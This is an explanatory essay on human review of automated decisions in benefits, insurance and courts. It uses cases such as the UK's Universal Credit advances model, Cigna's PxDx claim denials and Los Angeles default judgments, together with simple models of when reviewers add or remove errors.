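# Human Review of Automated Decisions: What Reviewers Can Achieve and Whose Knowledge Should Shape the Systems

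## What human review of automated decisions is and what it is meant to do

Human review of automated decisions is the practice of having a person check a computer system's decision, recommendation or score about someone. Public agencies use such systems on benefit claims, employers on job applications, lenders on credit applications, hospitals on patients, and courts on defendants awaiting trial. Governments often allow these uses only if a person takes part. In Canada, for example, federal agencies that use high-risk AI systems must leave the final decision to a person (Green, 2022, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*). The effect of this requirement depends on where in the process the person takes part and what they are there to do.

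### One request for money, from data to appeal

Universal Credit is the United Kingdom's main benefit for working-age people with low incomes. A new claimant waits five weeks for the first payment and can ask for an advance to cover the gap. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances in the 2024/25 financial year, totalling £0.8 billion. Some requests are fraudulent, so the department checks requests with a machine-learning model before it pays. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public description of the tool from December 2025, describes most of the steps a request goes through.

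People make choices that affect every new claimant's case before the claimant applies. DWP built the model from the outcomes of earlier advance requests, and somebody had to choose the score above which a new request counts as high risk. *Good decision making*, an article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, dates the model's use to around 2022.

When a claimant asks for an advance, the Universal Credit system automatically passes her claim data to the model, which returns a probability that the request is fraudulent. If the score is low and no other fraud control flags the request, it can go through automatically. If the score is high, the request goes to a DWP employee, who looks at the available information and approves or declines it. The referral does not include the score, and DWP mixes high-risk referrals with a randomly chosen control group, so the employee does not learn whether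 the model chose the case. In many other systems, the employee would see a recommendation such as "high risk, decline".

If the employee refuses the advance, the claimant can make a new request or ask the department to reconsider. DWP's description adds that payment decisions "can be appealed as standard". If that means an appeal to an independent tribunal, it is wrong for advances. *How do I challenge a Universal Credit advance decision?*, a guide for claimants from the charity Turn2us, says there is no right of appeal against a refusal or the amount. In the regulations, *Schedule 3 Decisions Against Which No Appeal Lies* (2013) covers decisions on payments on account, the legal category that includes advances, except for decisions on how the department later sets the payment against benefit. So on the ordinary route, only the department's own staff can reverse the refusal.

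For most other Universal Credit decisions, the claimant normally asks for reconsideration and can then go to a tribunal, and the decision notice has to explain this. The Child Poverty Action Group's report *You reap what you code* (2023) quotes a ruling on a notice that lacked the explanation. The judge held that the claimant could appeal to the tribunal without first asking for reconsideration. Without a proper notice, a claimant may never find out that anyone else can look at the case.

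Another group of people reviews the system as a whole rather than individual requests. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compared how often the model flagged different groups with how often employees then refused the flagged requests. The model was more likely to flag people who were not UK nationals, but employees refused flagged requests from UK nationals and non-nationals at equivalent rates. It also flagged some age groups more often even though they had fewer confirmed frauds. DWP decided to retrain the model. The comparison has a weakness, however. DWP counts a flag as correct when an employee then refuses payment, so wrongly refusing an honest claimant makes the model look more accurate.

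DWP calls the employee's role the "ultimate safeguard" and says the model makes no automated decisions. In an October 2026 written answer, the department stated that it uses no AI model to refer claims directly for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). A month later it was testing a model that selects existing Universal Credit claims for review, again with staff making every decision, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). These statements are compatible with the Advances model if choosing whom to check does not count as a decision and a check before payment does not count as an investigation. Being selected can still delay a claimant's payment. DWP puts the median delay for flagged requests that an employee then approves at one day, which is short, but the median does not show how long the longest waits are.

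### Terms

An automated decision system is software that makes, recommends or scores a decision about a person. It need not involve AI. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, includes systems that run on predefined rules. Some regulators use a narrower definition. ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, uses "automated decision-making" only for solely automated decisions with significant effects. How much a person must contribute before a decision falls outside that definition is therefore a legal question.

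In decision support, software produces a score or recommendation and a person makes the final choice. The Advances model works this way for the requests it flags. But if the person accepts an output mainly because a computer produced it (automation bias), the decision is in practice automated.

A reviewer checks an individual output and may confirm or change it. An override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the output. When a human is in the loop, a person must act on each case before the decision takes effect. When a human is on the loop, a person watches the system run and can step in, but cases can go through without anyone acting on them. When nobody watches the system, humans are off the loop.

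The use of "in the loop" also varies. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) count anyone involved in a particular decision as in the loop, even someone who merely could intervene. They also point out that whether a person is in the loop depends on what the loop includes. A lift has no operator if its task is to move between floors, but if the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger is the operator. The same is true of advances. If the loop includes only refusals that begin with a flag from the model, a person acts on every one, but if it includes all requests for an advance, many go through with nobody in the loop.

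Human review before a decision takes effect can stop a wrong refusal from reaching the claimant, without any effort on her part. Review on request happens afterwards, and only for people who learn of the decision and object to it. UK law has recently come to rely more on people objecting. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, a post on a legal blog, quotes the regulator's view that the new rules move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

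All of this concerns single cases, whereas institutional oversight is control by an organisation or public body over whether and how a system runs. Green makes the same distinction, and gives people's councils and public task forces as examples of governing an algorithm without reviewing each of its outputs.

### The jobs a reviewer may have

Rules that call for a person to be involved in automated decisions seldom specify that person's role. Crootof and colleagues give an illustrative list of nine roles, and one person may fill several at once.

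| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Improve the result by fixing errors, fitting it to the circumstances or countering bias | A doctor adjusts a risk estimate that assumes blood transfusions, because the patient refuses them |
| Resilience | Take over or shut the system down when it fails | A pilot takes control from a faulty autopilot |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | An official explains a refusal of parole |
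| Dignitary | Show respect for the person whom the decision affects | A judge, rather than a program, passes sentence |
| Accountability | Carry legal or moral responsibility | A doctor has the final say over a software recommendation |
| Stand-in | Serve as proof that somebody did something about the risk | An official signs off outputs as a box-ticking exercise |
| Friction | Slow the system down | A trader approves each high-speed trade |
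| Warm body | Keep a human job in existence | A profession insists that software assist its members and never replace them |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | A tax adviser enters a client's details |

A reviewer who is suited to one of these jobs may not be suited to another. The DWP employee is well placed to correct an error in a flagged request, because the employee has the evidence in the file and can approve payment. Crootof and colleagues observe that a person who has to justify a decision needs insight into how the machine reached its result, but does not need the power to change it. DWP withholds the score and the reason for the referral to guard against human bias, so the employee cannot tell the claimant why her request was checked when her neighbour's was not.

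Correcting bias is even harder for an employee who reviews individual cases, because the bias is a pattern across many cases. An employee could decide every flagged request correctly and never notice that the model flags too many people from one age group. DWP's analysts found the disparity because they had the totals, but they would not be able to help a claimant whose hardship is not recorded in the data. Attending to individual circumstances requires someone who can hear what is unusual about the case and has the discretion under the rules to act on it.

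Opinions differ on how human review serves dignity. In a strong version of the argument, the mere presence of a person makes a decision more humane, so any employee would do. In a weaker version, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, the value comes from what the person does, such as listening or letting the claimant contest the result. The weaker version is harder to satisfy in practice, because a reviewer who reads a file and never hears from the claimant adds little to the claimant's dignity.

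A reviewer can fairly be held responsible for a decision if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make it. Responsibility can also fall on someone who has none of these, whom the researchers M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge". Crootof and colleagues give the example of a clerk at an American motor vehicle office who hears angry drivers' complaints and can only reply that the computer allows nothing else. The clerk is an adequate interface and easy to blame, but cannot correct anything.

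The stated purpose of human review sometimes hides another. Doctors who argue that patients need a physician to catch the software's mistakes may be right, but they are also defending their own jobs. If mistakes are the real worry, better software might serve patients just as well. Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to state which role they intend the reviewer to play. That would make it possible to judge whether a reviewer succeeds, though it would not settle which role should take priority when two conflict.

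### Consistent rules and discretion

People wanted human judgment in official decisions before software was involved. Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, studied frontline workers such as teachers, police officers, judges and welfare staff, and argued that their daily decisions and routines effectively become the policy the public receives. Agencies have long tried to bind these workers with rules, but Lipsky thought this could only partly succeed, because much of the work is too complicated to reduce to a programmed format and much of it requires responding to the person in front of the worker. The public wants impartial treatment, but it also wants compassion and flexibility in special circumstances. More rules also do not necessarily mean less discretion. In the welfare departments he described, regulations were so long and changed so often that staff could apply them only selectively.

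Two of his cases, in which staff had the same kind of freedom to work around a rule, show why nobody has settled the argument. Hospitals for American military veterans could treat outpatients only if they expected to admit them soon. Doctors apparently used this exception to treat people who needed care but not a bed. After the rules changed to allow outpatient treatment, the pre-admission list at one hospital fell from 122 patients to 73 in five months. In Boston, the housing authority tried to integrate its projects racially with a 1968 rule that applicants would receive offers only in the three projects with the most vacancies. Staff who wanted to keep the better projects for elderly white tenants told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies, while other people's files went missing.

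Frontline workers are supposed to respond to individuals, but their workload forces them to process people in bulk, which Lipsky calls a "built-in contradiction" of the job.

Green traces the enthusiasm for human review to this dilemma. Software appeals to governments because they expect it to provide the consistency that frontline staff lack. It alarms people because it applies its rules even to those the rules do not fit. Requiring a human reviewer seems to offer both consistency and room for exceptions. But the agency then buys software partly to reduce discretion and relies on a reviewer to restore some of it, with no assurance that the reviewer will behave like the doctors rather than the housing officials.

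An assessment of what reviewers can achieve has to include the errors they remove, the errors they introduce and their working conditions. In *Humans in the loop*, Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025) ask what options reviewers have, what data they see, whether they have enough time and what liability they carry.

Human review leaves open whose knowledge should shape the system under review. By the time a case reaches a reviewer, other people have chosen the training data, what the software is built to determine and what information appears on the screen. The EDPS gives the example of a benefit claimant in hardship who has no documents to prove it, and recommends that the system hand such a case to a person. Designers can build in that handover only if they know such cases occur, and people who have been in that situation are the most likely to know.

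## When review removes errors and when it adds them

A reviewer can correct errors but can also overturn decisions that were right. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, that oversight can introduce inaccuracies and biases. Three numbers determine whether a reviewer reduces an agency's total wrong decisions.

### Errors before and after review

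Suppose a system makes yes/no decisions, such as whether to pay a claim, and a reviewer looks at every one. The system's error rate, e, is the share of its decisions that are wrong. The reviewer's detection rate, d, is the share of those wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects. The false override rate, f, is the share of the system's right decisions that the reviewer changes.

The reviewer misses a share 1 − d of the system's errors, which leaves e(1 − d) of all decisions wrong. Right outputs make up 1 − e of all decisions, and the reviewer spoils a share f of them, which adds (1 − e)f. So the error rate after review is

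e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Review lowers the error rate only if this sum is smaller than e, which happens when f is below e·d/(1 − e). This means the reviewer has to correct more decisions than they spoil, so more than half of their overrides have to be right.

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and 5% of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors corrects 300 of the 500. But if the same reviewer also wrongly changes 10% of the 9,500 correct decisions, this adds 950 errors, and the total rises from 500 to 1,150. Review reduces the total only if the reviewer wrongly changes less than about 3.2% of the correct decisions.

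The table shows what this reviewer (d = 60%, f = 10%) does to three systems that differ only in accuracy.

| System's error rate | Errors before review | Corrected | Spoiled | Errors after review | Break-even f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,600 | 15% |
| 5% | 500 | 300 | 950 | 1,150 | 3.2% |
| 1% | 100 | 60 | 990 | 1,030 | 0.6% |

The reviewer improves any system that is wrong more than about one time in seven and worsens any system that is wrong less often. A more accurate system is harder to improve by review because it has fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs that the reviewer could wrongly change. If a system has a 1% error rate, even a reviewer who caught every error would do net harm by changing slightly more than 1% of the correct outputs.

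A detection rate of 60% may also be too high. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) summarises an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors the researchers had planted. At 30% detection, the break-even false override rate for the 5% system falls to 1.6%.

In the example, an agency that counts only corrections would count 300 successes and miss the 950 correct decisions that reviewers made wrong. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes counting four outcomes: errors the reviewer corrects, errors the reviewer accepts, correct outputs the reviewer changes, and unclear cases the reviewer passes to someone else. The formula also needs adjusting when the output is an amount of money, because a reviewer may notice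 a wrong figure and replace it with another wrong figure.

Even if a reviewer never spoils a correct output, review stops being worth the time once errors are rare enough. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker whose checking of AI drafts has no downside except the time it takes. If an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, and a missed one takes ten hours to fix later, checking saves time only when more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. But nobody can assume that a system is that accurate, and on Lijo's figures, showing that it is with 95% confidence would take 352 checked drafts without an error.

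### When one kind of error is worse

So far every error has counted the same. If leaving a system error in place does k times as much harm as spoiling a right decision, review is worthwhile as long as f is below k·e·d/(1 − e). In the example with 5% errors, k would have to be a little more than three. If the 300 corrections restore benefits to families whom the system had wrongly refused, and the 950 spoiled decisions are small overpayments, review may well be worthwhile. If the reviewer instead stops 300 small overpayments and wrongly refuses 950 families, review does much more harm than it would if all errors were equally serious.

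In some settings the difference in harm is clear. When a pharmacist checks pills, according to *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust*, a false alarm may be a minor disruption while a miss could put the wrong drug in the bottle, so it makes sense to accept extra false alarms. For benefits or bail, people disagree about k, and no formula can settle it. Lijo faces a similar problem in weighing saved minutes against missed errors, and reports the relative weight at which the answer changes instead of choosing one. An agency could do the same by publishing how much worse a system error would have to be for its review to be worthwhile.

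Reviewers may also be better at catching one kind of error than the other. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise marked 5 out of 10, telling some that a colleague had marked it and others that an algorithm had. The exercise showed which answers were correct, so the teachers could work out the fair mark, which was 8 for some and 2 for others. When the original mark was too harsh, teachers who believed an algorithm had set it gave revised marks 22% further from the fair one than teachers who believed a colleague had. When the original mark was too generous, the supposed source made no significant difference.

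If caseworkers behave like these teachers, they will correct fewer wrongful refusals when the system made them than when a colleague did, and those are the errors that hurt claimants most. The evidence is indirect, since each teacher marked only one invented case and no pupil's grade depended on it.

### Ability and threshold

Two equally skilled reviewers can have very different detection rates if one is readier to intervene. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) separates skill from readiness to intervene using signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to describe how people notice faint signals such as a quiet tone. Here the signal is a wrong output. Wrong outputs look more suspicious to the reviewer on average, but some right ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine.

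Sensitivity is the reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias is the threshold of suspicion at which the reviewer intervenes. A reviewer who lowers this threshold catches more errors but also overrides more correct decisions. Only better sensitivity lets a reviewer catch more errors without overriding more correct decisions.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the standard formulas. Sensitivity is Z(H) − Z(F) and the threshold is −½[Z(H) + Z(F)], where H is the hit rate (here the detection rate), F is the false alarm rate (here the false override rate), and Z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. The reviewer in the example, with a detection rate of 60% and a false override rate of 10%, has a sensitivity of about 1.5 and a threshold of about 0.5. A positive threshold means that the reviewer already leans towards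 leaving outputs alone.

The same reviewer could avoid adding errors by being more cautious, but would then do little to improve an accurate system. On the usual assumption that suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, one for correct outputs and one for errors, the best threshold for the 5% system has the reviewer override fewer than 100 of the 10,000 outputs. That corrects about 62 errors and spoils about 34 right decisions, so errors fall from 500 to about 472. For the 20% system, the best threshold reduces errors from 2,000 to about 1,490. To improve an accurate system noticeably, an agency needs reviewers who are better at recognising errors. Telling the present ones to intervene more would increase errors.

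The formula treats the detection rate as fixed, but reviewers tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. As cancerous cells became rarer, the students missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. When one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, they missed 51.1% of those cells on average. Taking a majority vote among several students then raised the miss rate further, because when the typical voter is wrong more often than right, the majority is even more likely to be wrong.

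Some of this shift is sensible, because a person who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should demand stronger evidence for something rare. The shift becomes dangerous when the rare error matters most, as with a missed cancer or a wrongful detention.

The harm a decision does also affects a reviewer's threshold for flagging it. *On Bias in Detecting Bias* (Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which participants learned a company's rule for deserving a pay rise, then flagged decisions that looked biased against or in favour of an employee. They were readier to suspect bias when the company had denied a rise than when it had granted one. The outcome had a large effect on their threshold but only a small effect on their ability to tell biased decisions from fair ones. A reviewer with this habit would correct more wrongful denials, but would also overturn more of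 the justified ones and let unjustified approvals pass.

An automated recommendation can change which kind of error people make without changing how many they make. Benk and Miller asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of words, some with the help of an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who saw a recommendation accepted a theme on weaker evidence than people without AI, but their overall accuracy was about the same. Knowing more about the task made people better at telling whether a theme was present but did not stop them from accepting weaker evidence. If fraud checks worked the same way, staff could accuse more honest claimants even though their overall accuracy stayed the same.

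Langer and colleagues also count unfair outputs as errors, but point out that detecting them requires first choosing a standard of fairness. Two agencies with different standards could therefore calculate different detection rates from the same reviewer's overrides.

### Experiments on people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does.

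On average, the combinations of people and AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g). But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23, and by 0.27 in tasks where people chose between fixed options. The combination did better than either alone, by 0.46, when people were better than the AI, but it did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54, when the AI was better.

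Two tasks in the analysis show the split. The AI was right 73% of the time in both. People were right 55% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews and 81% of the time at identifying birds. With the AI's help, they reached 69% on the reviews and 90% on the birds. Adding a person therefore raised the AI's error rate from 27% to 31% on the reviews and cut it to 10% on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which means they have high sensitivity.

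These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers that hardly overlap with the first set. Again, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than the better of the two (by 0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, with small checks by the researchers. Results tended to be better when people and AI handled different parts of a task.

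Both analyses pool very different tasks, few of which resemble a caseworker's, but they still give reason to doubt that adding a person necessarily makes a system more accurate. An agency that compares its reviewers only with unaided staff will probably see an improvement, and may never learn that the system alone would have made fewer errors. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) note, however, that in radiology or bail decisions it may be worth including people even when the AI is more accurate overall, if they prevent rare but very serious errors.

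### Which cases reach the reviewer

Few agencies have the staff to review every output, so they send reviewers only some cases, such as refusals or outputs that the system marks as uncertain. This selection can make review reduce errors when reviewing every case would add them. In the earlier example of 10,000 decisions with 500 errors, suppose that the system refuses 1,000 claims and approves 9,000, with 250 errors in each group. If the same reviewer looks only at refusals, the reviewer corrects 150 errors but wrongly reverses 75 correct decisions. Errors fall from 500 to 425, whereas reviewing everything raised them to 1,150. Reviewing only refusals works better here because a quarter of them are wrong, compared with one in twenty of all decisions.

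Review reduces only wrongful refusals, which fall from 250 to 100. Wrongful approvals rise from 250 to 325, because nobody checks the system's approvals and the reviewer adds 75 by overturning correct refusals. The reviewer catches 60% of the errors in the cases reviewed, but only 30% of all the system's errors. In benefits, the unseen errors mostly cost the agency money. If a hospital's software wrongly rates a patient as low risk and nurses check only the high-risk ratings, the patient bears the consequences of the unseen error.

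An agency can estimate the errors in cases its reviewers don't normally see by sending them a random sample of those cases. The random control group that DWP mixes in with its high-risk referrals could serve this purpose.

When a system's confidence score determines which cases a person reviews, technical settings can matter more than the reviewer. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used OpenAI's model GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics, under eight reasonable set-ups. All eight agreed with human coders at similar rates, from 68.2% to 70.3%. Yorke then applied the same rule to each set-up, sending outputs with a confidence score below 0.99 to a human reviewer. The rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs, depending on the set-up.

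The rule worked fairly well under the default set-up. It flagged 36.0% of outputs, including about two-thirds of the labels that disagreed with the human coders, and 83.6% of the unflagged labels were right. When the model reasoned step by step first, the rule flagged only about 11 outputs even though about 380 were wrong, so a perfect reviewer could have corrected at most about 11 errors.

Part of the cause may be technical, because in that set-up the program could read the score before the model's answer was final. No human reviewer took part, and the task was sorting questions rather than making decisions about people. But an agency that promises human review of uncertain outputs could make the same mistake, and its reviewers would have no way of noticing.

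### AI flags in American food benefits

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households in the United States buy food. Starting in October 2027, a 2025 law will require states to pay part of the benefit costs if their payment errors amount to 6% or more of benefits. This error rate adds overpayments and underpayments together, so a dollar of either raises it by the same amount.

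*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) uses federal audit data to simulate three ways of choosing what experienced staff check before a payment goes out. In the first, a statistical risk score selects cases, and staff search predetermined parts of each file. In the second, an AI model reads every file and flags specific discrepancies. The third combines these methods. Staff check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search cases without flags.

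The results depend on assumptions about the AI and the staff. Chohlas-Wood assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in a file, that 80% of its flags point to real errors, and that a reviewer corrects 80% of the real errors flagged. Checking flags therefore corrects at most 64% of visible errors. Chohlas-Wood also assumes that an ordinary search of one part of a file succeeds half the time and takes twice as long as checking a flag.

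Of the 27 jurisdictions that start at or above 6%, the combined method brings 26 below that level, risk scores alone bring 25, and AI flags alone bring 19. Where both methods get below 6%, risk scores alone typically take about seven times as much review time as the combined method. The combined method still takes less review time in most jurisdictions when Chohlas-Wood varies the assumptions one at a time.

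The effect of AI flags alone is much less certain. They bring between 14 and all 27 jurisdictions below the threshold, depending on which errors the AI can recognise. In the main version, the AI never flags income that a household did not report, because nothing in the file would reveal it. With flags alone, California gets below 6% quickly, but Massachusetts runs out of errors that the AI can find. A flag can also draw attention away from other mistakes, because staff using the combined method do not search a flagged case for anything else.

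The simulation leaves out false overrides, in which staff act on a false flag and turn a correct payment into a wrong one. False flags only take up staff time. This omission may not matter much for the number of errors if 80% of flags are real, as the simulation assumes. Out of 100 flags, staff would correct 64 of the 80 real errors, so even if they acted on all 20 false flags, they would correct more payments than they made wrong. If only 20 of the 100 flags were real, staff would correct 16 errors, and acting on a fifth of the 80 false flags would cancel the gain. Chohlas-Wood keeps the share of real flags at 80% even when varying how many errors the AI detects, so a pilot would need to measure that share.

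The audit data cover only households that receive benefits, so they also leave out families that a state wrongly turned away. Chohlas-Wood acknowledges that extra checks could slow approvals and burden applicants with requests for documents. If some eligible families gave up as a result, the state's payment error rate would not show it.

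## What a reviewer can check with the time and information available

A reviewer's detection rate depends on skill, the time available for each case, and the information provided with it. An agency can calculate the total review time in advance. If a careful review takes 15 minutes, 10,000 cases take 2,500 hours, or about a year and a half of work for one full-time employee. At 1.2 seconds per case, they take about 3.3 hours.

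### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The figure of 1.2 seconds comes from a dispute over Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation with The Capitol Forum into Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system. Cigna keeps a list of the tests and treatments it accepts for particular illnesses. Software compares claims with the list and sends mismatches to the company's own doctors for denial. Former employees said that the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

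According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They spent about 100 hours in total, compared with the 75,000 hours it would have taken to spend 15 minutes on each claim.

If those records are accurate, the doctors' review had almost no effect on the number of errors, because a reviewer who signs off on every output leaves the error rate unchanged.

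The records do not show how many of the denials were wrong. Appeals would reveal few of the errors, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. In May 2023, the chair of a congressional committee that was requesting documents from Cigna cited figures for a different kind of decision, refusals to approve treatment in advance under the company's Medicare Advantage plans. Patients appealed about one in five of those refusals, and about 80% of the appeals succeeded, ProPublica reported. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than people who don't, so the 80% is a poor guide to how many of all those refusals were wrong, and an even poorer guide to errors in PxDx denials.

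Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that denials come after treatment and so affect only who pays. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides summarise their arguments, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim before approving a denial. In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

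Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. Their health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement by using PxDx. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading, which would let software decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). He let some of the patients pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition, but dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment.

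Drozd decided only whether the claims were plausible, and the case is still far from a verdict. In August 2026 the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026) left two of the six named plaintiffs in the case. Later that month both sides proposed a new timetable in a *Joint Stipulation*, under which Cigna would file its arguments against a class action in January 2027.

### Why the savings leave little time for review

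Suppose an agency's staff spend 20 minutes on each application, and new software cuts this to five by gathering the facts and recommending a decision. On 10,000 applications, the agency saves 2,500 hours. If it then adds a 15-minute review of each recommendation, the reviews take up all the time saved. An agency that bought the software to save staff time therefore has to review quickly or review fewer cases.

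Cigna's estimates for one test show the same conflict in dollars. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse screens the claim and a doctor reviews it, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so paying small claims was cheaper. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It expected to deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and to save about $2.4 million in medical costs, or roughly $135 a claim. At a few hundred dollars each, ordinary reviews would have cost more than the denials saved, so the plan made financial sense only if reviews were much cheaper.

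Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard that showed how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. A doctor who wants to do well on that measure has a reason to sign without taking the time to open the patient's file.

Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system, told ProPublica that reviewing every denial by hand would mean hiring many more doctors, and that everyone gains when insurers stop paying for care that patients don't need. His argument is reasonable if the denials are nearly always right, because checking them all would then cost more than it is worth. But someone has to review some of the denials properly to find out whether they are right. Reviewing a random 500 of 10,000 cases for 15 minutes each would take only 125 hours, but it would not help people wrongly denied among the other 9,500.

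Time is also short in public bodies that make no profit from a wrong decision. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) studies debt cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant does not respond, and in this court's debt cases only 6% of defendants respond. Court staff receive as many as 30,000 requests for these judgments each year and check each one against more than a dozen legal requirements in an average of four minutes. The case files the researchers collected ran to about 55 pages each, which leaves a little over four seconds a page.

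Worledge and colleagues had law students recheck 188 cases brought by companies that buy old debts. The court had granted judgment in all of them. About 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the sum, and 32% had errors that the company should have corrected before judgment. The researchers had drawn 92 of the cases at random from requests for judgment, without knowing the results. The court had granted all 92, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment.

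Court staff had no AI recommendation to defer to, so workload is more likely than automation bias to explain the missed errors. The students who rechecked the cases spent 14.1 minutes on each one. At that pace, 30,000 requests would take about 7,050 hours a year instead of 2,000. But more time alone might not be enough, because the students also worked from detailed written guidelines.

An average time per case also doesn't show how a reviewer's attention changes over a day. If a system is wrong 5% of the time and a reviewer spends four minutes on each output, about 80 minutes pass between errors. If the system is wrong 1% of the time, the gap is nearly seven hours. People tend to get worse at noticing rare events over long stretches of monitoring, which would add to the effect of rarity that Epping and colleagues found. The Los Angeles figures cannot separate the effects of fatigue and haste.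 To measure the effect of fatigue, an agency would have to compare the errors its reviewers miss early and late in a shift.

### What the reviewer's information can reveal

Fifteen minutes would not have helped Cigna's doctors much if they had only the claim to look at. Two of them told ProPublica that the claims lacked information as basic as the patient's race and gender, and the company's own list of what its doctors looked at does not include medical records. With more time, a doctor could have confirmed the software's finding that the codes did not match.

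Whether a reviewer can find an error depends on where it lies.

| Where the error lies | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| In the file | A company sues over a debt after the legal time limit, and the file gives the date of the last payment | Reading the file carefully |
| In facts outside the file | The person whom the company is suing has already paid | Asking the person, or checking another record |
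| In the rule or target | An insurer's list omits an illness for which a test is necessary | Questioning the list, or comparing results across many cases |

Software can work exactly as intended and still produce wrong decisions if its designers choose a bad target (what the software is built to predict or determine) or write a bad rule. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the error was in the rule, which calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income. A reviewer who only checks whether an output follows from the rule will approve such errors every time.

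One patient's dispute with Cigna involved both missing information and a bad criterion. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had persistent bone pain, and his doctor ordered a blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 cost. When van Terheyden appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. This criterion was nearly circular, since documenting a deficiency requires a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found that the test had been necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. The doctor who handled the appeal had enough information to notice the problem but applied a criterion that made that information irrelevant.

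These limits can go into the formula for errors after review. Let v be the share of the system's errors that the reviewer's information could reveal, and r the share of those that the reviewer actually finds. The detection rate is then

d = v × r

If half of the errors can be detected from the file and the reviewer finds 80% of those, the reviewer catches 40% of all errors. More time can help the reviewer find more of the detectable errors, but even a reviewer who found every one would catch only half of the total. To make more errors detectable, the agency has to give the reviewer more information, for instance by letting them telephone the claimant.

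### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authorities used a "risk classification model" to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of inaccuracy, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). When the model flagged someone as a fraud risk, a civil servant had to review the case manually. The civil servant received no information about why the score was high, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021).

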